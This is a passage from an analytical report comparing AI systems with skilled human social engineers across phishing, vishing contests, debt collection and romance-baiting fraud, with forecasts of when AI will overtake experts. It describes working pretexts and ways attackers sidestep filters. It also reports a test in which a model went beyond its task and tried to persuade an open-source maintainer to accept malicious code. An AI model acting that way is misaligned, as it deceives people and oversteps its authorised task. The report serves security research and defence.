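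Participants in the experiments were paid to stay and talk, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would give a stranger's messages 14 minutes of attention without payment. A social engineer faces the same obstacle and has to get a reply before conversational skill can help. Experiments that begin once the target is already talking don't test this step, and a human who knows the organisation may still be better at it.

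In at least one case, a model has tried social engineering on a real person without permission. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. AISI employs several of the researchers behind the contest with the debaters. A single attempt can't show how the model compares with a skilled human, but the setting was much closer to a real attack than a debate about the monarchy, because the maintainer hadn't agreed to take part and the model needed him or her to do something that would harm the project.

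## How does AI compare in phone calls and long deceptions?

AI can't flood a phone call with information as it did the text debates, because a caller can only talk as fast as the target can listen. At human speed, AI only tied with the expert debaters. Calls and long relationships may also be where skilled social engineers do best. In the few direct comparisons with humans, AI did well at collecting information and winning trust but worse at getting people to pay a debt. Only one of these comparisons, a 2024 contest, tested AI against professional social engineers.

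### A narrow human win at DEF CON

DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosts a vishing contest in which teams phone real companies from a soundproof booth in front of an audience. McKay describes the rules in *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks*. Typical objectives are to learn which antivirus software a company uses, find out how staff lock up at night, or get an employee to open a harmless web page. Callers can't ask for passwords, use fear or pose as the police, and the companies get no warning.

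In 2024 the organisers, JC and Stephanie Carruthers, added a match between people and AI, named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. They made up the human team themselves. Both are experienced social engineers (IBM's *John Henry vs. the chatbot* gives Stephanie Carruthers's job title as Chief People Hacker), but they hadn't competed for almost 11 years. Perry Carpenter and Lisa Flynn built the AI caller.

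Each side had 22 minutes. According to Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, AI achieved 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450 because their objectives were worth 125 points on average and AI's about 85. The humans had a pretext that got them high-value information at the start of the call, while AI had to work up to it.

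Carpenter argues that the targets trusted the AI as much as they trusted the humans, and that a better pretext could be added to the AI's instructions. It could, once somebody had thought of it, but inventing a pretext that suits a particular company is a large part of a social engineer's skill. People had also written the AI's instructions, so the contest was between two professionals and an AI system with two human designers.

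One match is also weak evidence of who is better. If the two sides were equally good at achieving objectives, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12 would happen about 46% of the time. Even that figure assumes the objectives are independent, but one talkative employee can supply several. The 50-point margin is smaller than the value of an average objective. McKay independently confirms that the humans narrowly won, but the detailed account comes from Carpenter, who was on the losing side and writes for a company that sells security training.

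### Separate contests for people and bots

In 2025 people and AI competed in separate contests. Five teams entered the first "Battle of the Bots", in which AI callers phoned real people. *Hacking the Human Voice*, by DirectDefense, the security firm that won, explains that the judges considered technical innovation and creativity as well as the objectives each bot achieved. Scores in the human contest included research done beforehand and costumes. The results therefore don't show whether any bot could beat a human team.

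At the contest, DirectDefense's bot persuaded someone to visit a web page and read out the error code on it, which is among the most valuable things a caller can achieve. *Vishing*, Wintermeyer's report from the audience, says that many bots took several seconds to answer, one insulted the person it had called, and others kept repeating the same question. DirectDefense puts its own bot's response time at under 0.8 seconds, so a good team could already avoid slow answers.

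The human teams prepared far more than a mass fraudster would. Stephanie Carruthers told the privacy company DeleteMe that teams spend hundreds of hours on research and practice before their 22 minutes of calls. Wintermeyer estimates that about 30% of the calls in 2025 ended quickly and the rest produced something useful. One caller posed as the assistant manager of a fast-food branch that had run out of cheese, having learned that the chain identifies branches by number and often runs short. Another found that the target company had filed for bankruptcy a week before the contest and successfully posed as a consultant working on the liquidation. Nobody has tested AI against a team that prepared that much.

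The 2025 judges also asked human callers to pretend to be bots and to say at the start that the call was automated. Many targets cooperated anyway, and some gave commands to the supposed bot, such as asking it to repeat itself. So an AI caller may not need to pass as human to collect routine information.

DEF CON again listed separate contests for people and bots in 2026. Two accounts of the human contest describe which techniques worked, though neither covers a match against AI. *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34* (2026), by CovertSwarm, a firm that took part, reports that simple pretexts delivered with urgency did better than elaborate scripts. OneSource's *What DEF CON 34's social engineering challenge revealed about trust, training* found that the best pretexts gave employees an ordinary reason to be helpful, such as a new colleague who needed to get set up. If simple pretexts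 work best, AI has less to learn than the 2024 result suggests, and the main difficulty may be knowing enough about the company to choose the right one.

The speaker in ONE Conference's *Vishing At Scale* has personally made more than a thousand vishing calls and now runs the same operations with AI callers against large companies and government bodies. The speaker says AI does better at some parts of the work and humans at others, though this is an experienced red teamer's judgement rather than the result of a controlled study.

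### Getting information and getting money

The best evidence on whether AI can get people to pay over the phone comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on consumer loans, using a randomised experiment and a comparison of borrowers just either side of a cut-off. In both, AI was substantially worse than human callers at getting borrowers to repay.

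When humans took over from AI six days after the missed payment, they closed much, but not all, of the gap. A year later, borrowers AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), suggests that AI may be less able to get promises that feel binding.

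Getting a borrower to pay is much harder than getting a helpful employee to name the company's antivirus software, because the borrower has good reason to delay. It is also closer to what a fraudster needs. But the calls predate today's voice models, since an earlier version of the paper, *Better than Human?* (2024), reported the same result in February 2024. The AI callers were also collecting real debts rather than deceiving anyone.

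More recent voice AI has done well at job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) compared AI and human interviewers in a field experiment on hiring. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer, and the AI's interviews were more consistent, which was associated with collecting more useful information. Unlike the target of an attack, though, job applicants want to answer questions. Across the three comparisons, AI got more answers than the professionals at DEF CON and interviewed applicants well, but did worse when it had to get money out of reluctant people.

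The debt collection result conflicts with the text experiment in which AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did. That experiment used a much newer model, and participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus rather than their own savings. It isn't clear whether the better model, the switch from speech to text or the smaller sacrifice explains the difference.

### How well do automated scam calls work?

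In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had AI phone 240 people playing employees of an invented company, and it got sensitive information from 52% of them. The rate was 77% among people who had not been warned about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. This difference is a log odds ratio of 1.9, almost twice the gap between AI and the human expert in the Braunschweig email trial. The target's wariness may therefore matter more than whether the caller is human.

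The 77% success rate is probably much higher than a criminal would achieve, because the participants had agreed to take part and the secrets weren't real. No human made the same calls, so the study doesn't show whether AI or human callers are better. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning people had received. Both figures work out at about 38 cents per call, successful or not. That would buy ten minutes of a person's time at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, so AI calls weren't clearly cheaper than very low-paid labour.

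A larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), did include human voices. It gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5% said they would or weren't sure. For the most successful call, in which a cloned voice played a sister in distress, the figure was 36.1%.

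The researchers' summary is titled *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, but the study compared AI with recordings of human voices, not with scammers, and a recording can't respond to doubt. AI may also have done worse in one of the scams, a request for a donation. The human-voiced version reached 32.6%, while the published odds ratios imply roughly 24% for all versions together. With only about 110 people in each condition, that gap could be due to chance.

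Heiding and colleagues see cheap automation, rather than superhuman persuasion, as the main danger at present. They estimate that human callers lose $27 an hour at US wages, while three of the six AI voice systems make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour and the other three lose money. A single AI line would have to call continuously for 226 to 655 days to recover the cost of building the system. An attacker running 100 lines at once could recover it in two to seven days, if there were enough people to call.

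Low wages also change this comparison. If the researchers used the same US wage as in their email study ($34.55 an hour), a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour. A fraud operation that paid callers $2.25 an hour would make a profit of around $5 an hour from each one, more than from one AI line.

### Can listeners recognise an AI voice?

AI's voice is probably no longer its main weakness. In Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues' *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by people and half by AI, and identified 37.5% correctly. The researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so this score can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. A separate measure of how well listeners could distinguish the two kinds of voice was about zero, which is better evidence that they couldn't tell.

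Listeners' most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Many listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a real person, although the researchers had put the same hesitations into both versions. But the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds and used two AI voices and two human speakers, so other voices might have been easier to recognise.

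In the larger study by Heiding and colleagues, participants correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time but human voices only 24 to 46% of the time. They seem to have been suspicious of callers in general rather than good at spotting AI. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that people instead tended to assume AI voices were human. Telling them how well AI can imitate regional accents reduced this tendency. Whether people suspect AI may therefore depend on what they expect to hear.

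All of these experiments used recordings. A live call gives AI more chances to expose itself, such as by pausing too long or repeating a question. Criminals have nevertheless started using AI for live calls. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Group-IB on a criminal service in which AI plays an invented bank employee for the whole call. The service's existence doesn't show that its calls succeed more often than a human's.

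### Seven days with a false friend

Romance-baiting is a long fraud in which a false romance or friendship leads the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) divides it into three stages: the hook (first contact), the line (building trust) and the sinker (taking the money). The researchers tested AI on a harmless version of the second stage.

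Twenty-two volunteers each texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was AI. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The volunteers trusted the AI partner more on a combined score from several questionnaires (p = 0.007). About 46% (roughly ten people) installed the app that the AI recommended, while 18% (roughly four) installed the one that the human recommended. The log odds ratio is +1.32, larger than any AI lead in the phishing trials.

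That lead is much less certain than the result for trust. Because each volunteer met both partners, the right test counts only people who installed one app and not the other. If all four who installed the human's app also installed AI's, then six people installed only AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four installed only the human's app, the figure rises to 7%. The two partners also recommended different apps, with different pretexts. The human offered a puzzle game and AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have just preferred the productivity tool.

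The human partners weren't expert deceivers either. They came from the lead researcher's university, had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and probably perform better. The headline of Prada (2026), *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, is therefore too strong.

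The volunteers ranged in age from 18 to over 65, but the researchers recruited them through a university and its networks, so they may not resemble typical victims. Another ten people enrolled and withdrew, reportedly for reasons unrelated to the study. If people who disliked chatting to strangers were more likely to leave, both partners' success rates are too high. That would matter less for comparing the two partners, because everyone who stayed had talked to both.

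AI may have won largely by paying more attention. Volunteers sent it 70 to 80% of all their messages, and several described it as a good listener. The researchers had slowed its replies to a human pace, so it didn't overwhelm people with text as AI did in the debates, but it was always available and showed interest. A human who gave one volunteer undivided attention might have done as well, but workers in fraud operations often manage dozens of conversations at once, so a distracted human is a realistic comparison.

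People also accepted the AI's excuses for some serious mistakes, including forgetting one volunteer's name and introducing itself to someone twice. But after the researchers revealed that one partner was AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but hindsight could only help people choose correctly if the partners had seemed different. The deception may therefore have depended on volunteers not expecting AI, and it could become harder as people learn to consider the possibility.

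### Inside the fraud operations

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, many of them forced into the job by traffickers, and 30 had more senior roles. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on first contact and building trust. The paper's abstract applies that share to scam labour in general, but other operations may divide the work differently.

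Managers give these workers scripts and detailed playbooks to follow, so that new recruits can start quickly without much social skill. AI doesn't need to match an expert to replace these workers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said people in their operations used AI every day, mainly to translate, improve the tone of messages and draft replies. A minority described trials in which AI helped one worker talk to several victims at once.

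None of the insiders reported that AI had taken over the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI. AI could therefore be better than these workers at winning trust for some time before it replaced them. Falling AI prices or police raids on the compounds could lead to that replacement even if AI's skill didn't improve.

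In all 145 accounts, senior specialists take over when it is time to get the victim's money. They have to improvise, notice changes in the victim's mood and overcome resistance, and one mistake can waste weeks of work. But managers' preference for humans at this stage isn't evidence that AI would do worse, because none of the insiders described a test. The stage is short and needs few people, so automating it would save little labor while putting weeks of work at risk.

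### Which stages cross over first?

The table lists the available comparisons in the order of an attack's stages. The human competitors differ too much across these comparisons, so the table can't give a single ranking of AI against experts.

| Task | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making first contact by email | Red team or security researcher | AI ahead in Hoxhunt's latest published figures, human ahead in Braunschweig |
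| Collecting information by phone | Two professional social engineers | AI achieved more objectives, humans scored more points |
| Building trust by text for a week | University recruits with six hours' training | AI ahead |
| Getting someone to install an app | The same recruits | AI probably ahead |
| Getting a late debt paid by phone | Human callers | Humans well ahead of older AI |
| Taking a victim's savings | Nobody | No comparison |

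AI seems to overtake humans earliest where the work is repetitive, the human workers are inexperienced or overstretched, and a failed attempt has minor consequences. Those conditions apply to early conversation in a long fraud, but not to winning the trust of a target whom an expert has chosen and studied. The week-long experiment provides little evidence about how AI compares in that second kind of work.

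Fraud operations already pass victims from junior workers to senior ones, so AI doesn't need to be good at every stage. It could take the junior role and leave the final request to a specialist. The closest test of such a handover is Choi and colleagues' debt-collection study, in which human callers recovered most of what AI had lost. Some of the shortfall remained, which suggests that a weak start can still do some damage, though the AI callers had to demand money from the first call, whereas AI in a long fraud would only have to be pleasant.

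### Tasks without any comparison

No published study compares AI with experts at deceiving people face to face. A red teamer who talks their way past a reception desk uses clothing, posture and confidence, and can see who is paying attention. AI can research the building and suggest a pretext, but a person still has to walk in. Live video is less of an obstacle for AI than physical presence. Fraud operations routinely use software that replaces a worker's face during short video calls, but the worker still does the talking, so these calls don't show what AI could do alone.

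There is also no comparison of AI and humans in operations that involve several people. Attackers may phone different departments and use what one employee reveals to sound credible to the next, or have a second person confirm the first one's story. At DEF CON in 2026, callers collected small details that would make this possible, such as which department handles lost laptops. AI could run many identities at once without having to coordinate staff, but it would have to keep their stories consistent and notice when one target had warned another.

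The longest frauds are similarly untested. The volunteers had to keep talking for 15 minutes a day for seven days, whereas these frauds last for months and a real target can stop replying at any time. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings to compare AI with specialists, so only the criminals who run these operations could make that comparison now.

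## When will AI be ahead across the whole of social engineering?

Nobody has tested AI against experts at the hardest kinds of social engineering, so any date for the whole field is a forecast. AI is probably already ahead at mass email and at open persuasion by text. It may not beat skilled humans at complete operations against well-guarded targets until around 2029, though that date is very uncertain.

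### How have earlier forecasts fared?

The best-known prediction came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Altman said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion long before it became superhuman at general intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that 2025 proved him right, and points to the danger of chatbots that seem to understand their users. The contests in which AI out-argued champion debaters are better evidence, although AI only tied with them at human speed and length. Altman predicted the order of events but gave no date, so nobody can fully judge the prediction yet.

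Fred Heiding's team made two forecasts about phishing. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, May 2024) predicted that language models would surpass human capability "within the coming years". The article says 60% of participants fell for AI-automated phishing, about as many as fell for experts' emails. But that figure is close to the 62% who fell for emails GPT-4 wrote with expert help. Only 37% fell for the emails it wrote alone, so AI was further behind than the article's summary suggests. After their second contest ended in a tie, Heiding and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at the same pace, models "will soon surpass human experts".

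Both forecasts look right for mass email, because Hoxhunt's AI overtook its red team in March 2025. The question is still open for individually tailored email, since a human expert clearly beat small models in Braunschweig. In the conclusion of their 2026 journal version, Heiding and colleagues describe AI as level with experts and don't repeat the forecast there. They report the same 2024 experiment, so the change isn't evidence that progress stopped.

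Official forecasts have mostly dealt with how much AI would help attackers. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that within two years AI would almost certainly make social engineering more effective and harder to detect. It expected novices to gain most, from a low base, and organised criminals and states to gain less. The phishing experiments broadly support this.

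The same assessment predicted that by 2025 everyone would struggle to tell whether an email or a password reset was genuine, whatever they knew about security. That seems too strong for trained staff. Fewer than 3% of Hoxhunt's users clicked on phishing emails from its AI in March 2025, though some of the others probably ignored the email without recognising it as phishing.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and said it expected skilled attackers to stay involved. On the UK government analysts' scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. The forecast covers hacking as a whole, so it could hold even if AI overtakes humans at deceiving people.

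Forecasters have tried to put a number on this question using OpenAI's own risk ratings. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people for *AI 2025 Forecasts* between November 2024 and January 2025, and asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a "High" persuasion risk, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model "Medium". The median answer was 40%, and ten forecasters on Metaculus gave 41% (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, 2025). In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it rated this way, so neither forecast can be checked.

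The survey's respondents were unusually bullish about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Yet Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had underestimated AI on a test of hacking skills. Their median forecast was 62%, and the best score was 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance to a "High" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Epoch AI counts as having happened. These results don't suggest that they generally exaggerated dangerous abilities. But even a clear answer on persuasion would only have been a company's rating of its own model, not a comparison with skilled social engineers.

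### What a trend line can and can't do

Hoxhunt's three contests are the only repeated series with large samples. On the log odds scale, AI's position relative to the red team was −0.38 in March 2023, −0.09 in November 2024 and +0.22 in March 2025. The table shows three ways to draw a straight line through these results. The last column assumes the human click rate stays at 2.25%.

| Line through | Gain per month | Crossover | AI's lead in December 2026 | AI's click rate in December 2026 |
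|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 0.015 | May 2025 | +0.27 | 2.9% |
| Last two rounds | 0.078 | Turn of 2024 to 2025 | +1.84 | 12.7% |
| All three rounds (best fit) | 0.022 | October 2024 | +0.57 | 3.9% |

The best-fitting line shows AI overtaking humans a month before a round that the humans won. The monthly gains in the other two lines differ by a factor of five, so they give very different estimates of AI's present lead.

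We can't tell from the data which rate is right. The first interval includes the switch from ChatGPT to Hoxhunt's own agent, so the gain reflects both progress in AI and a change of method. The length of the last interval is uncertain because Hoxhunt dates the final round to March 2025 in some places and February in others. If the February date is correct, the interval was three months rather than four, and the monthly gain was 0.10.

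Chance could explain the apparent acceleration too. Hoxhunt hasn't published how many human-written emails it sent in the later rounds. If it sent 5,000 each time, the gain of 0.31 between those rounds has a margin of error of about 0.27. The true gain could then have been as small as 0.04 in four months, a slower rate than in the first interval.

In November 2024 the series did support one useful prediction, because AI was so close behind that even the slow rate would have put it ahead within about six months. Uncertainty about the rate matters much more when the gap is larger. AI trailed the human expert in Braunschweig by 1.02, which would take 13 months to close at the fast rate and almost six years at the slow one.

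### How far behind are the tests?

By December 2026, newer models had overtaken every AI system tested in published comparisons with skilled humans. The most recent comparisons, the persuasion experiments, ended in May 2026 and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hoxhunt's last round with published figures was 21 months old by December. The match between AI and professional callers at DEF CON took place in August 2024, and the debt-collection calls were older.

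Academic publishing adds to the delay. Heiding and colleagues submitted the journal paper on their 2024 contest in October 2025, and it came out in February 2026. The Braunschweig paper by Czybik and colleagues came out in August 2026, but it tested small models, chosen for privacy. Readers of a recent paper can therefore mistake old or weak AI for current AI.

It is hard to estimate how much AI has improved at deception since these tests. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be more than a 50-fold increase in 21 months. AI probably hasn't improved nearly that fast at deception, because feedback is scarcer. Newer models also aren't always more persuasive. In the large persuasion study, GPT-4.5 was less persuasive than GPT-4o.

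The delay matters most where the tested AI had technical faults. Small models in Braunschweig mixed up people with similar names, some DEF CON bots took several seconds to answer, and the AI in the week-long friendship experiment forgot a volunteer's name. Current models probably have fewer such faults. Better models would improve mass email less, because the tested AI already wrote well and most recipients ignore even a good message.

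### A forecast for each task

The percentages below are the author's judgement of the chance that AI will have overtaken skilled humans by each date. "Overtaken" means that the best available AI, with no human help during the attack, succeeds more often than experienced professionals against the same targets.

| Task | Latest evidence | By December 2026 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
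| Mass email | AI ahead of one red team | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Individually tailored email | Human ahead of small models | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Open persuasion by text | AI ahead of champion debaters | Over 95% | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Live phone calls | Narrow human win in 2024 | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Deceptions lasting weeks or months | AI ahead of briefly trained recruits | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| Full operations against guarded targets | No comparison | 15% | 50% | 70% |

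AI most likely overtook professionals at mass email in late 2024 or 2025. The main remaining doubt is how good Hoxhunt's human-written emails were. A new round could settle this if the red team submitted its best work and the organisers split recipients at random and published the number of emails on each side. It should also measure leaked credentials and how often recipients report the emails, as well as clicks. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports using these extra measures.

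The main reason to think AI has caught up at tailored email is that leading models are much better at research than the small ones tested in Braunschweig, though the size of the human's lead there is the main reason for doubt. A rerun with a leading model wouldn't take much work. If experts again got 24% of people to click, about 890 emails on each side would be enough to detect an AI lead of 0.3 on the log odds scale. At seven minutes per email, the experts would need just over 100 hours in total, or about ten hours each for ten experts.

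AI's lead in open persuasion by text is the best established of the six, but it comes from writing quickly and at length, and an AI posing as a colleague would have to give up most of that speed and length. There is perhaps a 65% chance that AI already beats skilled deceivers in a text chat at human speed. A direct test would compare how well AI and experienced red teamers get employees to accept a false identity.

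Phone calls are harder to judge because the evidence is old. AI nearly beat human callers in 2024, and listeners in later studies often couldn't tell its voice from a human's. But skilled callers find pretexts that suit a particular company, and AI callers did badly at collecting debts. To settle the question, organisers could randomly assign consenting companies to AI or professional callers and let each side do its own research. If the professionals succeeded on 40% of calls, about 385 calls on each side would usually be enough to detect an AI lead of ten percentage points.

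Constant attention helps AI in long deceptions, but slow feedback hurts it. It has probably already overtaken the low-level workers who build trust in fraud operations. The lower figures in the table refer to the specialists who take over when it is time to get the money. No ethical experiment can risk people's savings, but a two- or three-month trial could compare AI with experienced undercover investigators. At the end, each would ask volunteers to do something harmless that requires real effort.

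Full operations are probably where AI will overtake skilled humans last. The attacker has to choose whom to approach, keep several false identities consistent and notice when one employee has warned another. AI's ability to make many attempts also helps less against a guarded organisation, because a few clumsy ones can put everyone on alert. AI's rapid progress at long software tasks is a reason to expect it to learn this kind of planning within a few years. To test whether AI is ahead, researchers could run authorised exercises that randomly assign each organisation a human or an AI red team. If humans reached their goal half the time and AI 70% of the time, reliably detecting the difference would take about 90 organisations in each group.

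AI might outperform professionals at full operations but still do worse than them at another task, such as long frauds. The chance that it has overtaken them at all six tasks is therefore slightly lower than the chance in the last row, at about 45% by the end of 2028 and 65% by the end of 2030. The median forecast is 2029, seven years after capable chatbots became widely available. In earlier cases, AI took between two and twenty years to cross the upper part of the human range.

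These figures exclude face-to-face deception and skilled humans who use AI. Those humans may stay ahead of AI alone for some time.

### How long before criminals catch up?

A lead in tests doesn't show up in crime immediately. In April 2025, just after its AI first beat humans, Hoxhunt predicted that criminal phishing services would "soon" adopt AI agents for spear phishing on a mass scale. It estimated that AI wrote between 0.7% and 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024.

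The share of emails with signs of AI stayed below 5% for most of 2025. Baker and Cartier found that it then jumped to 56% in December and was 40% in January 2026. The rise is even sharper as a ratio. For every 100 emails without signs of AI, there were about four with them in November, 127 in December and 67 in January.

These estimates are based on what emails look like. The clues included neatly labelled code, emojis, rounded buttons, highlighted boxes with a thick left border, and polished, formal grammar. Language models often produce emails with these features, but so do some human designers. The method also misses plain emails that AI wrote and any use of AI to research targets or make phone calls.

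One popular phishing kit could explain much of the jump. The suspected AI emails shared many design features whichever company they imitated. If thousands of criminals used a single template made by AI, every copy would count as a suspected AI email. Baker and Cartier don't give the sample sizes, though November's was smaller than the other two. Their figures are good evidence that phishing changed in December 2025, but they don't reliably show how many criminals had started using AI.

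The emails that arrived differed from those Hoxhunt had predicted. Nearly a fifth offered fake rewards such as free phones or car emergency kits, and others imitated banks or HR departments. Hoxhunt's technology chief, Pyry Åvist, said in Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) that AI wasn't yet creating completely new attacks but was making traditional ones more convincing and faster to produce. Failed attempts at automatic personalisation were as common at the end of 2025 as at the start.

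AI-styled emails reached half of reported phishing about three years after the release of ChatGPT and about nine months after AI first won a large contest. Well-researched AI spear phishing was still uncommon in early 2026. The author estimates about a 70% chance that it will make up at least a tenth of reported phishing by the end of 2028.

More skilled criminals have been slower to let AI talk to victims. Baker and Cartier describe an alliance of hacking groups, linked to the breaches of MGM's casinos and Jaguar Land Rover, that can imitate voices and faces but still needs human social engineers to make its phone calls. Callback phishing, where an email persuades the victim to ring the attacker, may be easier for AI. The victim has already accepted the pretext and expects to reach a call centre, so an automated voice would arouse little suspicion.

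Many criminals want AI for reasons unrelated to beating experts. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), describes how AI lets fraudsters enter new countries at low cost by translating their scams and making their impersonations culturally believable. Others mainly want help with software. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Those accounts may not include people who used AI only for fraud, so they can't show how common AI fraud is.

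Crime totals can't show when AI overtakes humans either. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the industry group APWG, counted 425,808 phishing sites in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023. Phone fraud rose by 20% from the previous quarter, text-message phishing by 40%, and attempts to trick businesses into sending wire transfers by 88%. But APWG doesn't attribute these increases to AI, and much of the rise in wire-transfer fraud came from a single gang. There were also more phishing sites in April 2023 (597,789), when human red teams still beat ChatGPT.

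### What could slow or reverse AI's lead?

Some defences would make social engineering less successful without changing who is better at it. Suppose a human gets 10% of employees to give up a password and AI gets 12.6%. If the company then requires a second check that blocks four out of five stolen passwords, the success rates fall to 2% and 2.5%. The harm falls by 80%, but AI's lead on the log odds scale only shrinks from 0.26 to 0.24.

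Most identity checks work whether the impostor is a person or a machine. Calling a manager back on a known number, for example, exposes either. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, AI has made phishing more effective, but familiar defences still help a great deal. Attackers may respond by persuading someone to skip the check, which would make phone skills more valuable than email skills. That would favour humans for as long as they are better at calls.

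Email filters could block a larger share of AI-written phishing than human-written phishing if they recognised AI's style. Heiding and colleagues tested language models on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught every AI-written email and all nine written by experts, missing only some ordinary scams. GPT-4o caught just 15% of the AI emails aimed at real people, so detection depends heavily on which model checks the emails.

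Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that such a filter is practical. With no false alarms among 18, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. Even a 1% rate would be a nuisance, because if one email in 200 is phishing, the filter would raise about two false alarms for every attack it catches. Cost is less of an obstacle, since checking 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9. But attackers can run their own emails through similar filters and rewrite any that get flagged.

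Safeguards built into AI models are more likely to delay criminals than to change what AI can do. The models that Heiding and colleagues used never refused to research a target, and the models' safeguards didn't prevent the experiment. Providers can still ban accounts and watch for suspicious patterns. If these measures keep criminals away from the best models, they will have to use open ones, which anyone can run without supervision. Criminal use would then trail the best AI by the time it takes open models to catch up.

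AI could lose a lead if targets become warier, particularly in conversation. Someone who suspects that a caller is a machine can ask unexpected questions or demand proof, and AI lost credibility faster than humans did when people caught it giving false advice. In email, suspicion affects humans and AI more evenly, because a person who distrusts every unexpected message will ignore a human's email as readily as an AI's.

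Humans could also retake the lead for a while by inventing new tricks. Baker and Cartier report that when Hoxhunt copied a new trick that puts a fake meeting in the recipient's calendar, people fell for it four to six times as often as for an average test. In March 2025, AI led the red team by a factor of only 1.24, so a human who thought of such a trick first would have beaten the AI easily until somebody added it to the AI's instructions.
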